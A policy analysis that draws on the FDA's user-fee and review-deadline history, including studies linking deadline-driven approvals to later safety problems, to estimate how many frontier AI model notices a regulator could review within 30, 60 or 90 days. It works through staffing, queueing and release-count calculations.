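GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) shows how much the FDA's review work changed in the Act's first decade. The approval times in the table include the months companies spent answering the FDA's objections between review rounds.

| Measure | Around the start of the fees | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biologics | About 1,300 (1993) | About 2,300 |
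| Spending on these reviews | $120 million (1992) | $324 million |
| Share of spending from fees | 7% (1993) | Nearly 50% |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months |

There is no comparable on-time figure from before the Act, because the FDA had no target share to meet.

Reviews became faster only gradually, because the FDA had to collect the fees before it could hire, and new reviewers needed training. It spent $9 million of fee money in 1993, $40 million in 1994 and $74 million in 1995. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (Cantor, September 1997) found that review and approval had taken a third less time since 1993 than before the Act. Part of that early gain probably had other causes, since fees still covered so little of the cost. The median time for standard drugs took eight years to fall by about half. On that record, an AI regulator that began collecting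 fees in 2027 might be clearly faster by about 2031, and it would need public money in the meantime.

Some drugs took longer to approve despite the extra money. For standard drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, the median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. Fee income had fallen short of the FDA's estimates, and the 1997 renewal had given reviewers new duties, such as meeting companies within set times. GAO thought the heavier workload might be leaving staff with less training and driving some to quit.

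The median time for biologics, medicines made from living material, ranged from 12 to 32 months between 1993 and 2001, partly because the FDA received few applications for them. An AI regulator that received ten notices a year would have similarly erratic figures, and one difficult model could make its year look slow.

Fees also don't help until the agency fills the posts they pay for. The FDA now publishes its progress towards its hiring goals each quarter in *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*. An AI law could require the same, so that Congress would learn of empty posts before reviews ran late.

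### After the 2025 staff cuts

In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 posts in layoffs that affected more than one in six employees, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a paper on drugs that harm the heart. Reviewers still met nearly all their commitments on the 53 novel drugs and biologics that the FDA approved that year, according to an Endpoints News analysis described in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reported that median review times matched the targets.

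There were some signs of strain. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets calculated that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. The Endpoints analysis could easily have missed some of these delays, because it covered only approved drugs and so left out any still waiting for an overdue decision. The FDA's own preliminary figures for fiscal 2025 also show a small decline. By the end of September the agency was meeting eight of its ten review targets and could no longer reach the other two, even if it finished every remaining review on time.

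The cuts may have done more damage to work that had no deadline. The Division of Drug Information, which handled safety reports and answered questions about drug risks, lost between 75% and 90% of its staff. Short-staffed managers have good reason to protect the work that Congress measures. A frontier model regulator might likewise keep up with new notices by neglecting models it had already cleared.

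### Ninety agency days for a medical device

Device makers also pay fees in return for review targets. A company whose device resembles one already on the market can usually seek clearance under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA aims to decide most of these applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

Suppose a company applies on 1 March to sell a new blood-pressure monitor. On day 60 the reviewers ask for further accuracy tests, which take the company 100 days. The reviewers then need another 25 days and clear the monitor in early September. The FDA has used 85 days and met its target, but the company has waited 185. If the tests had taken only ten days, the company would have waited 95 days for the same work by the agency.

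The FDA's agreements with device makers include a shared target for the average total time to a decision, in calendar days. The target gives both sides a reason to cut the number of questions and the time spent answering them. A shared target would suit AI reviews too, because a developer that is slow to provide logs or model access can delay a decision as much as an understaffed regulator can.

### Deadlines and drug safety

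In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to later leave the market for safety reasons or receive a "black-box" warning, a prominent label for serious risks. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready".

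The agency economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues replied in a letter to the journal. Carpenter admitted that his team had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. The percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more mistakes could still change the result noticeably.

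The FDA also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before a deadline. In the corrected data, only 28% did. The two sides may have counted deadlines differently, since a drug that needs a second round of review gets a new target date.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues is more thorough. They first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review. For priority drugs under the Act, that chance was about eight times as high in month six, when the deadline fell, as in month four. Before the Act there was no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of decisions.

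They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for the others, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p).

If 5% of the other drugs received a warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline received one. The study's standard errors imply 95% ranges for the odds ratios of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

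Rushed work at the end of a review could explain the pattern. In the last weeks, FDA staff usually settle the label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers. Staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing to finish labels and had too little time to consult outside advisers. An AI regulator would probably also leave the conditions for release until last, so a late start on testing could lead to badly drafted safeguards even if the tests were sound.

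### Whether hard cases explain the pattern

The properties that make a drug hard to review, and so more likely to reach the deadline, may also make it dangerous. In that case the deadline would do no harm, and more time might not have prevented the problem. The raw comparison of 15% with 5% can't rule this out.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for it by controlling for the disease, the drug's priority status, the year the company applied, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. They also compared drugs that were similar on such measures. But a drug can be hard to judge for reasons these measures miss, such as an ambiguous trial result, and they acknowledge that a study of past approvals can't rule out every hidden difference.

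Their timing results give another reason to doubt that difficulty explains everything. After 1997 the FDA approved few standard drugs well before the ten-month deadline, so most of the standard drugs in the comparison group had probably missed it. If harder cases simply took longer, those late drugs should have been the most dangerous, but they did not appear to be. However, the comparison could make them look safer than they were. Some had gone through another round of review, in which the company could fix problems. They also had less time on the market for dangers to emerge, and the controls covered the year of application rather than the year of approval.

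Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided much of this difficulty by studying calendar dates unrelated to any particular drug. They collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea through 2014. December accounted for 18.6% of all approvals, more than twice its share under an even spread. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

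Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The US estimate is less certain than the EU one because it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance under the strictest controls. In the United States, an increase of nine percentage points in December's share of the year's FDA approvals was associated with 10% more reports per December drug. This suggests that a heavy workload makes rushing more harmful.

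The researchers tested whether officials were saving hard cases for December. The drugs approved that month were no more chemically novel than others and had not been under review for unusually long. Companies didn't appear to time risky applications for a December decision, because drugs with December target dates had no more adverse reports than the rest. These tests make the rival explanation less likely than it was in the earlier studies, but officials still chose which drugs to approve in December and may have seen differences that the data don't record. Popular drugs also attract more reports because more people take them, though the American results held when the researchers controlled for use.

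The study concerns informal deadlines, so it can't show how much harm a legal one does. But it suggests that abolishing legal deadlines would not stop officials from rushing. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU, but this assumes that reported deaths are a good measure of deaths the drugs caused. They also couldn't count the patients who benefited from earlier approval. Carpenter and colleagues likewise accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

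Among other remedies, Cohen and colleagues propose holding drugs approved in a busy period for one more check before final clearance. An AI regulator could do the same with models it cleared in the last few days of a window, perhaps by limiting them to selected customers for another two weeks. The check would have to come before a developer published a model's weights.

### Whether fees make the regulator dependent

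Critics of the Act argue that the FDA has become too close to the companies that pay it. Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, cites a 1998 survey by the consumer group Public Citizen, where he worked, in which FDA physicians reported having opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. The number is worrying, but reviewers disagree in any large agency, and Lurie doesn't give a figure from before the fees for comparison.

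He also points to GAO's finding that companies or the FDA later withdrew a larger share of new drugs for safety reasons. The share rose from 1.56% of drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But it was 3.10% over the eight years before the Act and 3.47% over the eight years after it, a difference so small that the FDA saw no real increase. In the first four years of the fees, the rate was about half the earlier rate. If company money had quickly corrupted the FDA's judgement, we would expect the rate to have risen in those years. The later rise fits better with the heavier workload and shorter deadlines after 1997, though a few unlucky approvals could also explain it.

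By law, the FDA may spend company fees only on drug reviews, and the fees must add to the public money already going to that work, according to *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, a report by the Congressional Research Service. This prevents Congress from simply replacing public funds with fees. But to be sure of meeting the minimum for public spending on drug reviews, the agency spent 3 to 10% more than required in seven of the first nine years. Together with pay rises that Congress had not funded, this left less for food safety and medical devices.

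A company pays its application fee before it knows the FDA's answer, so a single payment gives it little influence over the decision. The original yearly fees on marketed drugs did give the FDA some financial interest in approvals, because each new drug could bring in later fees. Companies have more influence when the Act comes up for renewal, because they help shape the targets and the FDA would lose a large part of its review budget if the Act expired.

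The statistical studies therefore support a worry about haste better than one about favouritism. They can't separate the two completely, because the fees and the deadlines arrived together. But Cohen and colleagues found December surges in several countries with different review targets, which suggests that officials in many systems feel pressure to produce approvals. An AI law could reduce the risk of dependence by collecting fees without letting companies negotiate how fast reviews must be.

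### Fees from about ten developers

The FDA receives between 100 and 150 new drug applications a year, so losing a few does little harm to its budget. A frontier model regulator might have only ten companies to charge. Suppose it employs 40 reviewers at $350,000 each, the cost the Institute for Progress assumes for technical staff. If each developer files one notice a year, the regulator needs a fee of $1.4 million per notice. If two developers then skip a year, it loses $2.8 million, enough to pay eight reviewers, and it could hardly dismiss them and rehire them a year later.

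A yearly levy like New York's would solve most of this problem, though the income would still depend on the number of developers. If two of the ten companies merged with others or left the market, the remaining eight would each have to pay $1.75 million.

Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would be easier on small companies but would make the regulator depend more on the largest one. If that company paid 40% of the $14 million, a dispute over its bill could leave 16 reviewers without funding. A reserve equal to a year's costs would let the regulator keep them while a court settled the dispute. The FDA's first years of charging fees suggest that legislators would have to fill the reserve with public money, because fees alone would take too long.

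Ten companies can also agree on a position more easily than an industry of hundreds, and any of them might be a reviewer's next employer. Public money would still have to cover a fixed share of the costs, as it does at the FDA, so that no group of payers could close the office by refusing to support its renewal. The law could set the levy by a formula with no expiry date, which would remove the payers' chance to bargain every five years.

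## How many frontier model notices could be reviewed in 30, 60 or 90 days

A regulator with three review teams could examine about 22 models a year if each review took six weeks. But if nine notices arrived on the same day, it would miss a 60-day deadline for six of them. Yearly capacity is therefore a poor guide to how long a developer would wait. A short calculation gives rough estimates of both, and readers can repeat it with their own numbers.

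### The calculation

The example starts from 36 staff, the lowest published count for the AI Office's technical unit. If half of them are free for reviews, 18 people can form three teams of five, with three people left over. After holidays, leave and training, each team works about 45 weeks a year. With six-week reviews, the yearly capacity is

reviews a year = teams × working weeks ÷ weeks per review = 3 × 45 ÷ 6 = 22.5.

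Utilisation is the share of the teams' available time that incoming notices take up:

utilisation = (notices a year × weeks per review) ÷ (teams × working weeks a year).

Fourteen notices a year would bring 84 weeks of work for teams that have 135 weeks available, a utilisation of 0.62.

The six weeks are an assumption. Five people would work 150 staff days in that time, compared with a guess of 20 to 60 staff days for CAISI's 22-day test of GLM-5.2. The extra time would let a team read the developer's safety argument, ask questions, test the model with and without its safeguards, and write a decision that could withstand a court challenge.

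A small change in staff can have a large effect on capacity, because a team has to be complete before it can take a notice. With 40 staff instead of 36, half the staff would be 20 people, enough for a fourth team. Capacity would rise by a third, to 30 reviews a year.

### How many notices a year

The number of notices depends mainly on which releases the law covers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish enough information to count their releases between November 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's list of changes to its Gemini service give dates for most of their models. The dates for OpenAI's models come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks software release and retirement dates.

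| Scope | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Total | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagships: the developer's most capable general model so far | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 0.62 |
| Major versions: every new numbered general model, counting same-day launches once | 13 | 9 | 10 | 32 | 1.42 |
| Substantial updates: every separately named text model, including small and specialised ones | 15 | 13 | 27 | 55 | 2.44 |

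The three teams could keep up only with notices for flagship models. If the law covered every major version, they would receive 32 notices a year and finish reviewing 22 or 23. After two years, 19 notices would be waiting, and a developer that filed then would wait about ten months for its review to begin.

How to count versions of the same model is a matter of judgement. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, as their predecessors did. The table counts the pair as one launch under the first two scopes and as two models under the third. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a similar pair, Gemini 4 Argon and a version for defensive cyber security that only approved customers can use. A regulator could test such a pair's capabilities once, on the version with fewer safeguards, and then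 test the other version's safeguards.

Even the widest count leaves out changes to a model that keeps its name. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to improve the style and quality of its answers. Officials would probably not want a notice for that, but an update released the same way could weaken the model's refusals. A loosely worded law, however, could cover far too many models. In September 2026, Google released five speech and music models and OpenAI released two image models, none of which the table includes.

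The totals also leave out xAI and Meta. Tech Dev Notes recorded that xAI's developer documentation added Grok 4.5 on 8 July (*xAI Docs*, 2026) and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. If xAI and Meta together released six flagships a year, the narrowest scope would produce 20 notices and a utilisation of 0.89.

The pace of launches may also be rising. The three developers launched 14 major versions in the first six months of the period and 18 in the second. Three more launches followed within nine days in November. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* dates Gemini 4 Hydrogen to 12 November. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November.

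### Why waits grow before the teams are full

At a utilisation of 0.89, the teams would be free for about a ninth of their time, but queues would still form because notices don't arrive at even intervals. When several come close together, the teams can clear the queue only in the time not taken up by later notices. That is half their time at a utilisation of 0.5 but only a twentieth at 0.95, where the next cluster usually arrives before they have dealt with the last one.

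Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the average wait. For three teams, with notices arriving at random and every review taking the same time, it is approximately

wait before a review starts = weeks per review × u^1.83 ÷ (6 × (1 − u)),

where u is the utilisation. The term 1 − u is the teams' spare time, and when it is small, halving it roughly doubles the wait. With 18 notices a year, u is 0.8 and the wait is 6 × 0.665 ÷ 1.2, or 3.3 weeks. Adding the six-week review gives about 65 days from notice to decision.

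| Notices a year | Utilisation | Average wait | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.4 weeks | 45 days |
| 14 | 0.62 | 1.1 weeks | 50 days |
| 18 | 0.80 | 3.3 weeks | 65 days |
| 20 | 0.89 | 7.3 weeks | 93 days |
| 21 | 0.93 | 13.2 weeks | 135 days |

The 21st notice adds about as much to the average delay as the previous four or so combined. To meet a 60-day deadline reliably, a regulator would therefore need to keep its teams well below full capacity, perhaps near 60%, and justify the apparent idle time to whoever sets its budget. Even then, some reviews would finish late, because an average of 50 days includes cases that take much longer.

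### When notices arrive together

The formula gives long-run averages, which don't show how slow reviews are in the worst months. If nine notices arrive on day 0, the three teams finish three reviews on day 42, three on day 84 and the last three on day 126. None of the reviews meets a 30-day deadline, three meet a 60-day deadline and six meet a 90-day deadline.

CAISI's results depend on which estimate of its staff is right. If half its staff were free, it would also have three teams with 30 people, but eight with 80. The table compares the two cases for short, medium and long reviews.

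| Teams | Weeks per review | Days on which reviews finish | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (AI Office, or CAISI with 30 staff) | 2 | 14, 28, 42 | 6 of 9 | 9 | 9 | 67 |
| 3 | 6 | 42, 84, 126 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 10 | 70, 140, 210 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| 8 (CAISI with 80 staff) | 2 | 14, 28 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 180 |
| 8 | 6 | 42, 84 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 60 |
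| 8 | 10 | 70, 140 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 36 |

In a middle case, CAISI would have about 43 people, the number its 2026 funding could cover, and four review teams. They would finish four six-week reviews within 60 days and eight within 90. CAISI may also be unable to commit half its staff to reviews, since Congress wants the same people to test Chinese models.

A regulator could realistically receive nine notices in a month. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released nine general-purpose models in September 2026. Anthropic and Google give the release dates of their five models. OpenAI's index of announcements lists the other four, and their dates come from endoflife.date. September was an unusual month. The nine models made up seven launches when counted as major versions, while no other month had more than three launches and January had none.

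The releases came in two groups almost three weeks apart. The next table assumes that each developer filed its notice the same number of days before its planned release, and that the three teams take the notices in order and spend six weeks on each. The teams would therefore still be reviewing the first group when the second arrived.

| Released | Model | Days from notice to decision |
|---|---|---|
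| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42 |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 42 |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 82 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 63 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 64 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 105 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 |

Three reviews meet a 60-day deadline and six meet a 90-day deadline, the same as when all nine notices arrive at once. A gap of three weeks is too short to help when a review takes six weeks. Reviewing notices in order of arrival also means that GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber security, waits 40 days for a free team because Gemini 3.8 Flash arrived a day earlier. A regulator would probably want to review the most dangerous models first, but then developers of less dangerous models couldn't predict their place in the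 queue.

Combining the notices for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and those for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, would reduce the total from nine to seven. Four of the seven reviews would then be done within 60 days and six within 90, while the last would take 98 days.

Safety work can cause releases to bunch together. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add safety testing. The model then came out within two days of its rivals from Anthropic and Google. An objection window could have the same effect if developers with delayed models all became free to release them at once.

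The law would also have to define "release". GPT-5.6's limited preview began on 26 June (MacRumors, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview*, 2026), 13 days before its general release. If the review window had to end before the preview, the regulator would have needed the notice 13 days earlier.

### Ways to reduce the load

Covering only flagships would have the largest effect in a month like September. The nine notices would become two, one for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and the other for GPT-6 Astra, and both reviews would finish on time under a 60-day window. But this would exempt a developer's second-best model, which may be almost as capable as its best. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price. A cheaper model will probably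 also reach more people, including those who want to misuse it.

Product names are an unreliable way to decide which models the law should cover. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and Astra scored 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, Flash scored 19.1% and Astra 57.9%. The law could instead cover models that pass a threshold on tests of dangerous capabilities, as the voluntary US framework does for hacking. Someone would then have to run those tests before anyone knew whether a notice was due, so some of the work would happen before the review window opened.

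A regulator could also review every notice on paper and test only the models that raise doubts. If the paper review takes two weeks, and one model in three needs four more weeks of testing, the average review falls from six weeks to 3.3 and capacity rises to 40 reviews a year. Utilisation for all 32 major versions would fall to 0.79. If nine notices arrived at once, the teams could finish the paper reviews by day 42, clearing six models, and finish testing the other three by day 70.

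The number of notices regulators could review depends heavily on how many models need testing. If they tested 55% of models, the same share of notices that CFIUS investigates, the average review would take 4.2 weeks. Reviewing the major versions would then take up almost all of the reviewers' time, so the queue would never reliably clear. Reviewers under pressure could also become more selective, as American merger reviewers may have done.

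Staggered filing would help regulators meet deadlines more than it would help developers release sooner. If the nine developers filed their notices in groups of three, 42 days apart, every review would finish 42 days after filing. But the last three models would still come out on day 126, because their developers would have waited 84 days for permission to file. Those developers could at least plan around a date they knew in advance.

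Rivals would find even that hard to accept. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released competing models on three successive days, so a six-week difference in filing dates could be worth a lot of money. Assigning the slots by lottery would be fairer than letting officials choose, and developers could be allowed to trade slots. It would be easier to introduce voluntary forecasts, in which each developer tells the regulator in confidence which quarter it expects to file in. Officials could then at least schedule leave, training and test-building for the quiet months.

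Borrowing only seven experts would be enough to meet a 90-day deadline for all nine reviews. With the 18 people already free, they would make five teams of five, which would finish five reviews on day 42 and the other four on day 84. Meeting a 60-day deadline would take nine teams, and therefore 27 borrowed experts, because no team could complete two six-week reviews in time.

The borrowed staff would have to be ready on the first day. If the two extra teams needed two weeks to get clearances and access to the models, the ninth review would end on day 98. A regulator would therefore have to train and clear the borrowed staff in advance, probably by having them join a few ordinary reviews each year. It would also need them just when other governments and private auditors were busiest with the same models.

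Governments could avoid some duplication by sharing tests. If the AI Office and CAISI each had three teams, divided the nine notices between them and accepted each other's results, they would finish six reviews on day 42 and the other three on day 84. If the government that hadn't run a test then took a week to read the results, it would decide those last three cases on day 91, one day after the 90-day window closed. Both would also need to receive the same version of each model at the same time, and they can't count on that, since the EU waited five months for Mythos. Some American results might be classified, and European officials couldn't base an objection on evidence they weren't allowed to see.

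Automated evaluation shortens only part of a review. For example, the six weeks might include one for access and setup, three for running tests, and two for interpreting the results and reaching a decision. Making the tests three times as fast would save two weeks, so reviews in the nine-notice case would finish on days 28, 56 and 84. Even if the tests took no time, the other three weeks of work would remain, and the last batch would finish on day 63.

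| Change | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: three teams, nine notices, six-week reviews | 0 | 3 | 6 | 22 |
| Flagships only, leaving two notices | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 22 |
| Paper review, with testing for a third | 4 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Three filing dates, counting from each filing | 0 | 9 | 9 | 22 |
| Seven borrowed experts all year | 0 | 5 | 9 | 37 |
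| Tests shared between two governments, before reading time | 0 | 6 | 9 | 45 between them |
| Tests three times as fast | 3 | 6 | 9 | 33 |

The paper review row assumes that each batch of three contains one model that needs testing, and that the teams finish all paper reviews before starting any tests. If the models that need testing all arrived first, the teams would still clear the other six by day 42, but they would clear fewer of them by day 30.

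Only selective testing and automation let the regulator make any of the nine decisions within 30 days, because only they shorten the six-week review itself. More staff, fewer notices and better scheduling reduce only the time a notice spends in the queue.

### Measured and assumed inputs

The counts of past releases are measurements, but their scope is a choice. The AI Office's staff of 36 is a published figure, while CAISI's headcount is an estimate. The other inputs are assumptions, and the next table changes them one at a time, keeping the rest as they were in the original example.

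| Input | Starting value | Basis | Plausible range | Reviews a year across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks per review | 6 | Assumed, with a few published tests as a guide | 10 to 2 | 13 to 67 |
| Share of staff free | One half | Assumed | One third to two thirds | 15 to 30 |
| People per team | 5 | Assumed | 8 to 4 | 15 to 30 |
| Staff | 36 | Published count for the AI Office | 36 to 40 | 22 to 30 |
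| Working weeks a year | 45 | Assumed | 42 to 47 | 21 to 23 |

Review length affects the result most. Capacity varies fivefold across the range of review lengths, while the number of notices varies fourfold between the narrowest and widest scopes. Review length also determines how soon a decision can be made, and adding teams would speed that up only if the extra people could examine several dangers in parallel.

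The estimate of 22 reviews a year also depends on the teams being interchangeable. If the regulator had only two biologists and every review needed one throughout, it could run only two reviews at a time, and capacity would fall to 15 a year. That limit wouldn't apply if each review needed a biologist for only two of its six weeks and the biology tests didn't all fall in the same two weeks.

CAISI could narrow the largest uncertainty without any new law by publishing just the start dates, end dates and staff days for its past evaluations, with the models' names removed. This would replace the six-week guess with a measured range.
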